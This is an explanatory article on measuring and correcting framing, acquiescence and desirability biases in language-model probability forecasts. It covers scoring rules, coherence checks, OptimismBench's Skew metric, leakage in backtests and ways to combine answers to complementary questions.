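# Reducing framing and desirability effects in language model forecasts at inference time

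## Biased forecasts and the scores that judge them

Language model forecasting uses AI systems trained on text to estimate the probabilities of future events, such as whether an economy will grow faster next quarter or whether a regulator will approve a drug. The same model can give different probabilities for the same event when the wording of the question changes, and it may also overestimate the probability of outcomes that sound good. Developers can try to remove these biases through training. Someone who has only the finished model can instead ask about the opposite event, remove emotive words, prompt for counter-arguments, or average the answers over several wordings, runs or models. These are inference-time corrections, because they act while the model is answering and don't change its trained parameters. Whether they make a forecast more accurate depends on what was wrong with it,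 and scoring the forecasts is necessary to find out.

### Questions, rules and probabilities

A binary forecasting question consists of a yes-or-no statement and a resolution rule, which names the source that will settle the answer. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives an example from FABench, its set of 287 questions posed as of July 1, 2026. The question is whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter, and the Office for National Statistics release of August 13 settles it.

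Resolution rules also cover unusual outcomes. Another FABench question is whether the Seattle Seahawks will beat the New England Patriots in the opening game of the 2026 American football season. A tie counts as No, and if the game is postponed and not finished by the end of September 9, the question is left unresolved. Such rules define the complement, which is the stated event not happening. Here the complement includes a tie as well as a Patriots win, so the probabilities of a Seahawks win and a Patriots win need not add up to 100%.

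To get a forecast, Wang and colleagues give the model the question with its dates, background and resolution criteria, and instruct it to return a short rationale and a probability from 0 to 1 that the stated Yes condition will be met. The model writes this probability as text, and nothing in the procedure forces it to be consistent with the one the same model would give if the question asked about the opposite outcome.

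### Four properties of a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A constant 50% scores 0.25 on any set of questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) treats that score as a sign of an uninformed forecaster. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it holds.

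Counting correct yes-or-no calls lacks this property, as Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* with two imaginary forecasters of an event whose true chance is 60%. Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. Both would call it a Yes, so they are right equally often, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

Good forecasters' Brier scores differ by much less than Alice's and Bob's. With search tools, GPT-6 Astra scored about 0.173 on FABench and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 0.181 (converted from the index that Wang and colleagues report).

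Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Suppose a model says 70% on twenty questions and twelve of the events happen, and says 30% on twenty others and six happen. The first group is off by 10 percentage points and the second is exact. The expected calibration error averages these gaps, weighted by the size of each group, which gives 0.05 here. Because few forecasts share exactly the same probability, researchers sort them into bins, usually ten. On FABench the calibration error was 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5, a much wider gap than one would expect from their Brier scores.

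A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about individual questions. Of the 287 FABench questions, 178 resolved Yes, so a forecaster who answered 62% every time would be perfectly calibrated on the set, with a Brier score of 0.236.

Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, whatever the forecasts' average level. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes as a measure of ranking that is independent of calibration. It equals the chance that a randomly picked event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly picked event that did not. Guessing at random gives an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose three events that happened had forecasts of 80%, 60% and 40%, and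 two that did not happen had forecasts of 50% and 20%. Pairing each event that happened with each that did not gives six pairs, five of which are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Yang and colleagues cite a 1973 decomposition of the score into a calibration term, a term for the inherent uncertainty of the events, and a resolution term, which is close to discrimination and improves the score. If five of ten questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who gives 50% for every question has perfect calibration, no discrimination and a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster gives 60% for the five events that happen and 40% for the five that do not. Its calibration is poor, since its "60%" events happened every time, but it has a better Brier score of 0.16 because it ranked every pair correctly. A remedy can therefore improve calibration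 and make the Brier score worse, or the reverse.

A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability, which can be checked without knowing any outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, check coherence by placing hypothetical bets against the model. In one of their examples, a model gave a 40.00% probability to a stock's return falling in one range, 38.33% to the adjacent range, and 81.67% to the two ranges together, although the parts add up to 78.33%. Someone who bets a third of a unit on each part and a third against the whole gains about 0.011 units however the stock moves.

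The simplest coherence rule is that the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, write it as P(statement) + P(negated statement) = 1. The complement gap is this sum minus 1, so a model that gives 70% to an event and 40% to its complement has a gap of +0.10, or 10 points. Coherence does not imply accuracy. A constant answer of 50% is coherent, as Imel and Qi (2026) note in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, but its Brier score is still 0.25. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

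### Three errors in one number

A stated probability can be too high for several reasons at once, and one number does not show which. It helps to write the parts down separately, in percentage points:

stated probability = unbiased view + acquiescence + tone + desirability

This is a bookkeeping device, not a theory of what happens inside a model. It also fails near 0% and 100%, where there is no room to add anything.

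Acquiescence is a tendency to favor whichever event the question states, whether that event is good or bad. The term comes from survey research, where people tend to agree with statements regardless of content; Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of about 10% for this effect. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) shows the bias in Jev, a model built to return probabilities. Given 480 pairs, each a statement and its negation, Jev answered "yes" to both halves in 31 pairs and "no" to both in one.

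The term can also be negative. Braun turned neutral two-option questions about legal texts into yes/no questions and gave them to five models. In English, answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%. When the question became "Do you disagree that...?", four of the five models still said "no" more often, even though "no" then meant agreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. The models are old and the task was classification, so it is unclear how far this carries over to forecasts, but it is a reason not to assume that the lean is always toward yes.

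Tone is the effect of word choice. "Will the minister finally face the consequences and resign?" and "Will the minister resign?" have the same resolution rule, so any difference between the answers comes from the wording. Acquiescence and tone both produce framing effects, which are changes in the forecast caused by wording when the event and the evidence stay the same.

Desirability is a bias toward good or wished-for outcomes and away from bad ones, however the question is worded. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (2019), participants looked at a stream of items and judged which of two factories they were visiting, one of them desirable. They chose the desirable factory more often than they actually visited it, and on weaker evidence. Whether people have such a bias is still contested. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017), whose subtitle reports an unsuccessful search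 for a genuinely motivational bias, explains that in studies of real-life events the experimenter controls neither how common the events are nor what people know about them, so apparent optimism may have other causes. For a language model, the term describes the direction of the error and need not imply that the model wishes for anything.

The three errors behave differently when the question is reversed. Suppose a student has a 60% chance of passing an exam on an unbiased view, and the model's forecasts are shifted 4 points by acquiescence and 6 points by desirability, leaving out tone. The model's forecast for passing is 60 + 4 + 6 = 70%. For not passing, the unbiased chance is 40%. Acquiescence again adds 4 points, because failure is now the outcome in the question, but desirability subtracts 6 because failure is bad, so the forecast is 40 + 4 − 6 = 38%.

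In general, with *u* for the unbiased view, *a* for acquiescence, *d* for desirability and *t*₁ and *t*₂ for the tone of the two wordings:

- P(success) = *u* + *a* + *t*₁ + *d*
- P(failure) = (100 − *u*) + *a* + *t*₂ − *d*
- complement gap = P(success) + P(failure) − 100 = 2*a* + *t*₁ + *t*₂

The gap does not depend on desirability. In the exam example, it is 8 points, twice the acquiescence, and it would be the same if desirability were 0 or 20 points instead of 6. Without acquiescence, the model would forecast 66% and 34%, which are coherent but 6 points too optimistic.

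The errors also affect the scores differently. A constant acquiescence bias raises every forecast by the same amount, so it harms calibration but doesn't change how events are ranked. Desirability bias raises some forecasts and lowers others, so it can rank events in the wrong order when a set includes both good and bad ones.

If forecasts are right on average, adding a constant error *e* to each one raises the Brier score by *e*². A bias of 10 percentage points therefore adds 0.01, slightly more than the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on FABench. A bias of 5 points adds only 0.0025, so even removing a modest bias completely improves the score only slightly.

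A bias can even improve the Brier score of forecasts that are not right on average. A forecaster with no knowledge and a 10-point acquiescence bias toward Yes would answer 60% to every question. On the FABench questions, 62% of which resolved Yes, those forecasts would score about 0.236, better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. In an earlier set that Wang and colleagues drew from the prediction market Polymarket, only 22% resolved Yes, and the same forecasts would score about 0.316. So when a remedy for acquiescence changes the Brier score, part of the change may reflect how the question writers phrased their questions.

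### OptimismBench and what its Skew measures

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure a lean toward good outcomes. It contains 60 short scenarios, ten each on academic life, business, everyday matters, health habits, public policy and projects at work. In one, a student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. The model estimates the probability that the student passes and, in a separate call with the same scenario, the probability that the student does not pass. The instructions tell it to ignore whether the outcome would be good or bad. Each question ran five to ten times. The analysis excludes answers of exactly 50, and leaving them out shifts the results by at most 1.3 points.

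From the two answers Cho and Koshiyama compute a number that they call Skew:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

They read a positive Skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Of 16 models from eight providers, 14 had a positive Skew, ranging from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had a negative Skew, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had +6.1. All 16 are older than the models in FABench.

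The results are stable in several respects. Across 17 models and six languages, Skew had a standard deviation of 7.2 points between models and 1.5 points between languages. Further tests added a sentence to the scenario, changed the perspective, warned the model about optimism or stated a base rate. Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat versions developers made by training them further. This training changed Skew a great deal, whatever Skew measures. Skew fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five Qwen models and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama models.

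The Skew formula expands to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which is the complement gap in points. Both probabilities are added, so a model that raises only its estimate of failure by 10 points scores as 10 points more "optimistic". A model that overestimates the probability of every good outcome by 20 points and underestimates that of every bad one by 20 has a Skew of zero.

The paper's own examples show the difficulty. Its abstract describes a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, and says that the missing 15 points reveal a distortion. The Skew is 70 − 85 = −15, more pessimistic than the average of any of the 16 models, though most readers would take the forecast as optimistic. In the appendix, GPT-5.4 gives the exam student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The Skew is −8, and the paper calls the pair pessimistic.

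Cho and Koshiyama look at the two sides separately for six models, in a pilot with five runs per question. The first three columns below are their figures, with the distances from 50 converted back to probabilities. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | P(success) − P(failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
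| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the largest Skew of the six because it rates both outcomes above 50. The paper calls this joint inflation rather than directional optimism, though the model is still counted among the 14 optimists. Haiku 4.5 and Pro 3.1 are also counted as optimists, even though on average they rate failure as more likely than success, and by a wider margin than Sonnet, which is classed as pessimistic. In the additive model, desirability cancels out of the Skew column and appears in the last column, mixed with the unbiased view.

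A model would also have a positive Skew if it overestimated the probability of success when asked about success but answered questions about failure without bias. The breakdown above counts this one-sided optimism as equal parts acquiescence and desirability. It cannot be distinguished from a simple bias toward whichever event the question states using the 60 pairs.

Such gaps also appear when neither outcome is good or bad. Imel and Qi tested three small open models on 24 artificial worlds with two possible outcomes each, such as a red token or a blue one. The prompt also gave a prior probability and reports from other agents, so it was not an ordinary forecasting question. Even when the prompt included a record stating which outcome had occurred, the sum of Qwen3-4B's two answers differed from 1 by an average of 0.17 in absolute terms. Of its 288 pairs of answers, 215 summed to exactly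 1, so the errors in the other 73 were large on average.

In a side experiment in OptimismBench, seven models rated how significant a scenario's opportunities and risks were, and all had a positive Skew, from +16 to +42. In another, they rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting, and six of the seven had a negative Skew. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the bias depends on the task. The Skew formula suggests a simpler explanation than bias. Opportunities and risks can both be significant, so the two ratings don't have to add up to 100. A negative Skew on recommendations means that the models gave low ratings to both acting and not acting.

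None of the 60 scenarios has an outcome. The student is invented and never sits the exam. Cho and Koshiyama chose this to isolate the direction of the bias from calibration error, but nobody can compute a Brier score, a calibration error or an AUROC from the answers. The lack of outcomes also undercuts their description of Sonnet 4.6 as nearly accurate about bad outcomes and too low on good ones, because Sonnet's average for failure is close to 50, which is the midpoint of the scale rather than a measured failure rate.

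Resolved questions would make it possible to separate acquiescence (*a*) from desirability (*d*). The questions would be split into those whose stated event is good and those whose stated event is bad, and the frequency of the events in each group would be subtracted from the average forecast. Ignoring the effect of tone, the difference estimates *a* + *d* for the good events and *a* − *d* for the bad ones. Half the sum of these differences then estimates *a*, and half of the first minus the second estimates *d*.

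## Telling a better forecast from a merely different one

A remedy for biased forecasts can change the model's answer or shrink the complement gap without improving the Brier score. Changes in the answer and the gap are visible as soon as the model replies, but the Brier score cannot be calculated until the events have resolved.

Suppose a model gives 70% to an event and 40% to its complement. The second answer implies 60% for the event. Averaging the two estimates gives 65% for the event and 35% for its complement, which closes the 10-point gap. If the event's true chance is 60%, replacing 70% with 65% improves the expected Brier score by 0.0075. If the true chance is 70%, the same change worsens the score by 0.0025.

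### Coherence without accuracy

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) measured coherence and accuracy on the same forecasts. They gave GPT-5.1 news articles and 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, and generated related questions for each question, including its complement. They then compared several ways of reconciling the answers with the original forecasts, which had a Brier score of 0.152. Incoherence in the table is the error on sets of probabilities that should add up to 100%.

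| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to the nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have an untrained language model reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a small model to reconcile them | −9.3% | −86% |

The untrained language model removed all the incoherence but made the forecasts less accurate. Averaging ten runs removed less than half of the incoherence, yet it improved the Brier score more than twice as much as moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set. The trained model also read the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, its gain fell to 2.7%, so most of its advantage seems to have come from evidence in the reasoning rather than from coherence.

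Coherence is also an unreliable guide to which forecaster is better. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared complement errors with Brier scores across models and prompts. The correlation was 0.60 on questions from forecasting platforms, so less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate, but it was −0.36 on questions generated from news articles. Adjusting a model's forecasts to remove arbitrage opportunities between them improved coherence but did not reliably improve accuracy.

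### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

The 1973 decomposition of the Brier score helps to explain where an improvement came from. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it in a few steps. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability *p* into one group. Let *q* be the share of that group's events that happened, and *b* the share of all events that happened. The average squared error within a group is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Averaging over the groups, weighted by size, and rearranging the second part gives:

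Brier score = average of (*p* − *q*)² − average of (*q* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

- The calibration term, (*p* − *q*)², is the squared distance between what the forecaster said and what happened. Lower is better.
- The resolution term, (*q* − *b*)², is large when the groups have very different outcomes. Higher is better, because the formula subtracts it.
- The uncertainty term, *b*(1 − *b*), depends only on the questions. It is 0.25 when half of the events happen and 0.09 when a tenth do.

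*Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) points out that if researchers group different probabilities into the same bin, the terms of the decomposed score may not add up exactly to the original score.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give an example that shows how the terms trade off. Imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope, and a separate question about each. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1% and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. One in five of the front-runners is elected, not one in ten, so this forecaster has worse calibration. The decomposition gives the following scores:

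| Forecaster | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 10% for five front-runners | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The forecaster who picked out the front-runners loses 0.0005 on calibration and gains 0.0019 on resolution.

The uncertainty term matters when two scores come from different questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested Claude and Qwen models, without search, on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. Claude Opus had a Brier score of 0.207 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.193 on questions that resolved from mid-2025 on. Its calibration term improved by 0.011, but its resolution got worse by 0.014. The newer questions also had less balanced outcomes, which lowered the uncertainty term by 0.018. Without that drop, the score would have been slightly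 worse on the newer questions.

When a remedy runs on the same questions as the original forecast, uncertainty stays the same, so any change in the score comes from calibration or resolution. Subtracting 5 points from every forecast can affect only calibration, unless some forecasts are close enough to 0% to hit the limit. To improve resolution, a remedy has to move some forecasts differently from others, in a way that is related to the outcomes.

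### The base-rate trap

Improving the calibration term is easy on a set of questions where most events don't happen, since almost anything that lowers the forecasts may help. Subtracting an amount *c* from a forecast *p* changes its squared error by *c*² − 2*c*(*p* − *y*), where *y* is the outcome. Averaged over questions, the change is:

change in Brier score = *c*² − 2*c* × (average forecast − share of events that happened)

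Suppose 35% of questions resolve Yes and the forecasts average 45%. Subtracting 5 points from each forecast changes the Brier score by 0.0025 − 0.1 × 0.10 = −0.0075. This improvement is three times as large as the 0.0025 gained by removing a constant 5-point bias from forecasts that are otherwise right on average.

Reversing the wording of every question leaves the events unchanged, but 65% of the questions now resolve Yes, and a coherent model's forecasts average 55%. The same subtraction now changes the score by 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.10 = +0.0125, so the forecasts get worse.

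The model in this example had no acquiescence to remove, because its answers to the two wordings added up to 100%. After the subtraction, they added up to 90%. Its actual error was staying too close to 50%, and lowering every forecast happened to offset this on one version of the questions. Over both versions, the average change was +0.0025, a small loss.

Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, ran into this problem with PaLM 2, a Google model that is now several generations old. They compared the model's forecasts with those of a prediction market inside Google, where employees trade a virtual currency, for 78 events open on August 1, 2022. A basic prompt had a Brier score of 0.1221, better than the market's 0.1334. Prompts based on strategies that help human forecasters, such as starting from base rates or arguing both sides, all did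 worse than the basic prompt.

Most of the events did not happen, and the basic prompt gave low probabilities. To see how much this mattered, Pratt and colleagues introduced a weighted Brier score, which averages the score on events that happened with the score on events that did not:

| Forecaster | Events that happened | Events that did not | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.2592 | 0.0901 | 0.1746 |
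| PaLM 2, basic prompt | 0.3407 | 0.0503 | 0.1955 |

The market did better on this measure. The weighted score is useful for diagnosing a lean toward No, but it would be a poor target. The scores imply that about a quarter of the events happened, but a forecaster who knew only that would get the best weighted score by always answering 50%. The basic prompt also did more than guess low, since its ordinary Brier score was better than the roughly 0.19 that a constant 25% forecast would have received.

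Pratt and colleagues then reworded each event to describe the opposite outcome. PaLM 2 gave the original events 25% on average, but its answers about the opposite outcomes implied 40% for the same events, so its average probabilities for the events and their opposites added up to only about 86%. The forecasts implied by the reversed wording had a Brier score of 0.1814, far worse than 0.1221. In another test, asking the model for a rationale before its answer raised its probabilities. Pratt and colleagues therefore suspect that the forecasting strategies scored worse because they raised the forecasts, not because they made the model worse at forecasting.

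### What averaging guarantees

Averaging several forecasts of the same event brings a gain that doesn't depend on the outcome. Call the individual forecasts *p*ᵢ, their average *m* and the outcome *y*. Each error is the sum of two parts:

*p*ᵢ − *y* = (*p*ᵢ − *m*) + (*m* − *y*)

Square both sides and average over the forecasts. The cross term disappears because the distances from the average add up to zero, leaving:

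(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*p*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*p*ᵢ − *m*)²

In other words, the Brier score of the average equals the members' mean Brier score minus their spread.

With two opposite wordings, one forecast is the direct answer and the other is 100% minus the answer about the complement. They differ by the complement gap, so each is half a gap from their average, and the spread is the gap squared, divided by 4. With a 10-point gap, the averaged forecast therefore scores 0.1² / 4 = 0.0025 better than the two forecasts do on average. In the earlier example, the two forecasts were 70% and 60%. If the event happens, they score 0.09 and 0.16, which average 0.125, while the 65% forecast scores 0.1225. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.425 and the 65% forecast scores 0.4225, which is again better by 0.0025.

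Averaging improves on the expected score of a member picked at random, but the best member may still beat the average. For example, PaLM 2's two wordings had a mean Brier score of 0.1518, and averaging their forecasts would certainly have improved on that. But to match the basic wording's score of 0.1221, the root-mean-square gap between the two forecasts would have had to be about 34 points. The mean gap was 14 points. Some individual gaps may have been much larger, but someone who already had the better wording could easily have lost accuracy by averaging.

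Li and colleagues tested four Claude models on the newer Polymarket questions. The models beat a constant forecast equal to the base rate by only 0.024 to 0.033, so a gain of 0.0025 would be about a tenth of that margin.

### How many questions a comparison needs

The average forecast's gain over a randomly chosen wording can be confirmed without outcomes, because it follows from the gap between the forecasts. Checking whether the average beats the wording someone would otherwise have used requires outcomes. The best test is to subtract the old squared error from the new one on each question, which removes most of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others.

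Even these paired differences are noisy. Suppose a remedy moves forecasts from 55% to 50% for events that happen half the time. The squared error rises by 0.0475 when an event happens and falls by 0.0525 when it doesn't. The average improvement is 0.0025, but the standard deviation across questions is 0.05.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, use the same multiplier. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, so the number needed is:

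(2.8 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² = 3,136

Larger gaps take far fewer questions to test. For forecasts near 50%, doubling the gap to 20 points makes the gain four times as large but the standard deviation only twice as large, so the test needs 784 questions. FABench's 287 questions would be enough to test a gap of about 33 points.

Comparisons between two models are noisier, because their forecasts on individual questions differ more than those of one model and a slightly adjusted version of it. Li and colleagues' interval for Claude Opus 4.1 against Opus 4.6 implies a standard deviation of about 0.16 per question. With that much noise, detecting a difference of 0.0025 would take more than 30,000 questions.

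These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but one election can settle dozens of them, so a real test may need more questions. Trying many remedies also makes a false positive more likely. If none of the 38 prompts in a trial had any effect, about one would still look significantly better by chance.

### Outcomes in the training data

The easiest way to get thousands of resolved questions is to use past events. In a backtest, researchers ask a model about these events as if the date were earlier, but the model may already have learned what happened. In their *Pitfalls* paper, Paleka and colleagues show that search tools can also reveal outcomes. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages from before the announcement, but one result still mentioned the prize. Using only resolved questions can also give away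 the answer. If a model knows that it is 2025 and that a question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 has resolved, it can infer that the answer is No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

A small amount of leakage can have a large effect. Zhang and Stadie model leakage as moving a forecast part of the way toward the outcome. If it moves the forecast halfway, the error halves and the squared error falls by 75%. They also trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, with the outcomes removed for one copy. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, four times the gain from averaging two forecasts that are 10 points apart.

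Using the same questions before and after a remedy doesn't fully solve the problem of leakage, because the remedy may change how much the model recalls. Under Zhang and Stadie's model, rewriting a question weakens the pull of the recalled outcome on the forecast. Suppose the forecast would be 60% without leakage, the event happened, and leakage moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 80%. If a neutral re-description means leakage moves the forecast only 30% of the way, the forecast falls to 72% and the squared error rises from 0.04 to about 0.078. The rewrite would look harmful even though the forecast without leakage was 60% both times.

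A common check for contamination compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found that four of five leading models looked contaminated on this kind of check even when every question had resolved after their cutoffs, because the models had more information about events close to the cutoff. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it learned from after the forecast date doesn't work reliably either. The safest approach is to collect forecasts before the outcomes exist, as *ForecastBench* does.

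### Market prices in the prompt

Prompts for unresolved questions can still contain a strong hint. ForecastBench takes half of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and some versions of its prompts include the current crowd forecast or market price. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

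Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared ForecastBench's own runs with and without the price. On the index used, higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of the 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price in the question set, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple testing. The forecasters included the superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that the leading AI systems have probably matched the superforecasters' accuracy.

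A market price can distort the test of a remedy in several ways. A model that sees a price of 70% may answer 70% for the event and 30% for its complement, leaving almost no inconsistency for the remedy to correct. A request for counter-arguments may look harmful because it moves the model away from an accurate price. Averaging several runs may look better than it otherwise would because it cancels random departures from the price. Leaving the price out of the prompt avoids these problems only if the model can't find it by searching. Paleka and colleagues suggest in *Pitfalls* that benchmarks should measure how much a forecaster improves on the crowd. Researchers could then show the model the price, because copying it would not raise the model's score.

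## Asking about the complement event

The most direct way to correct for acquiescence is to ask the model about both the event and its complement, then combine the two answers. This requires only one more forecast and works even for events that will take years to resolve.

### The procedure

1. Write the exact negation of the question, covering the resolution rules as well as the title.
2. Check that exactly one of the two questions will resolve Yes in every case the rules cover.
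3. Ask each question in a separate session, with the same background information and instructions.
4. Subtract the answer about the complement from 100%. This gives the model's implied forecast for the event.
5. Combine the direct forecast with the implied one.

Negating only a question's title may not produce its complement. Paleka and colleagues give an example from the forecasting site Metaculus about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars. The deadline in the title is "before 2030", but the rules count any landing up to December 31, 2030. If the negated question is whether SpaceX will fail to land people on Mars before 2030, a landing in June 2030 would make both questions resolve Yes. The rules also require at least one person to go outside, so the complement must count a landing where everyone stays in the ship as Yes.

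Everyday opposites can also leave some outcomes uncovered. "Will the student fail?" sounds more natural than "Will the student not pass?", but a student who withdraws from the exam may neither pass nor fail. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write the negated questions and their rules, and used another model call to reject pairs whose rules were not true opposites.

Correcting a pair of forecasts can make them less accurate if the two questions aren't exact complements. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, proves that moving a set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set lowers their expected total squared error, provided the events obey the assumed logical rule. Otherwise the error can rise. Kotawala tested this on 1,876 sets of related questions, with different models answering different questions in a set. The improvement was clear for negation pairs. For "A or B"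 questions it was only 0.0027 and not statistically significant, which Kotawala attributes to a few sets whose recorded outcomes broke the rule.

Step 3 uses separate sessions to keep the second answer independent of the first. If the context already includes the model's 70% forecast for the event, the model can subtract that from 100% and answer 30% for the complement without making a new estimate.

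### Three ways to combine the answers

In the earlier example of 70% for success and 40% for no success, the two forecasts to combine are 70% and 60%.

| Method | Calculation | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | (70 + 60) / 2 | 65.0% |
| Division by the sum | 70 / (70 + 40) | 63.6% |
| Average in log-odds | √(2.33 × 1.50) = 1.87, and 1.87 / 2.87 | 65.2% |

The third method uses odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A forecast of 70% has odds of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, and 60% has odds of 1.50. The method averages the logarithms of the two odds, which is equivalent to taking the square root of their product, and then converts the result back into a probability.

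The methods differ more for unlikely events. If a model gives 15% to an event and 95% to its complement, the simple average is 10%, the log-odds average is 8.8% and division by the sum gives 13.6%. Each method is exactly right for a different kind of error:

- The simple average is right if the model adds the same number of points to both answers. Here it would have added 5 points to 10% and 5 to 90%.
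- The log-odds average is right if the model multiplies the odds of whichever event the question states by the same factor. This is more plausible near 0% and 100%, where there is little room to add points.
- Division by the sum is right if the model inflates both probabilities by the same percentage. It takes 8.6 of the 10 excess points from the larger answer and only 1.4 from the smaller one, so it barely corrects an inflated forecast of a rare event.

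### What averaging cancels

The additive model introduced earlier shows what the simple average removes. There, the direct forecast of success is *u* + *a* + *t*₁ + *d*, the sum of the unbiased view, acquiescence, tone and desirability. Subtracting the forecast of failure, whose tone effect is *t*₂, from 100 gives the implied forecast of success:

100 − P(failure) = *u* − *a* − *t*₂ + *d*

Its average with the direct forecast is:

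combined forecast = *u* + *d* + (*t*₁ − *t*₂) / 2

Acquiescence raises the direct forecast and lowers the implied one by the same amount, so averaging the two removes it. Desirability raises both, because a model that overestimates the chance of success also underestimates the chance of failure, so all of it remains in the average. The effect of tone cancels only if each wording raises the forecast for the event it states by the same amount.

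In the earlier exam example, the model gave 70% for passing and 38% for not passing, when the unbiased chance of passing was 60%. The second answer implies 62% for passing, and averaging this with the first answer gives 66%. The remaining 6-point error is the desirability bias. If the forecasts were otherwise right on average, averaging the two answers would reduce the bias's contribution to the Brier score from 0.01 to 0.0036.

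Averaging can also make a forecast worse by removing an error that was offsetting another. Suppose acquiescence were −6 points instead of +4, with desirability still at +6. The model would then forecast 60% for passing, which is correct, and 28% for not passing. The second answer implies 72% for passing, so averaging would replace the correct forecast with 66%. This could happen in practice, since Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap of −7.7 points in *OptimismBench* corresponds to acquiescence of about −4 if tone is ignored.

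Averaging also doesn't correct errors when the two answers are coherent. A model that always answers halfway between its unbiased view and 50% would report a 90% chance as 70% and give the complement 30%. These answers add up to 100%, so the average is still 70%. Averaging also doesn't help if a model has missed an important piece of news and gives coherent answers without it.

The two forecasts don't have to count equally. If the direct forecast has weight *w* and the implied one 1 − *w*, the remaining acquiescence is (2*w* − 1)*a*, so a weight of 75% on the direct forecast removes half of the acquiescence. Unequal weights make sense if one wording gets better answers, as the original wording did with PaLM 2.

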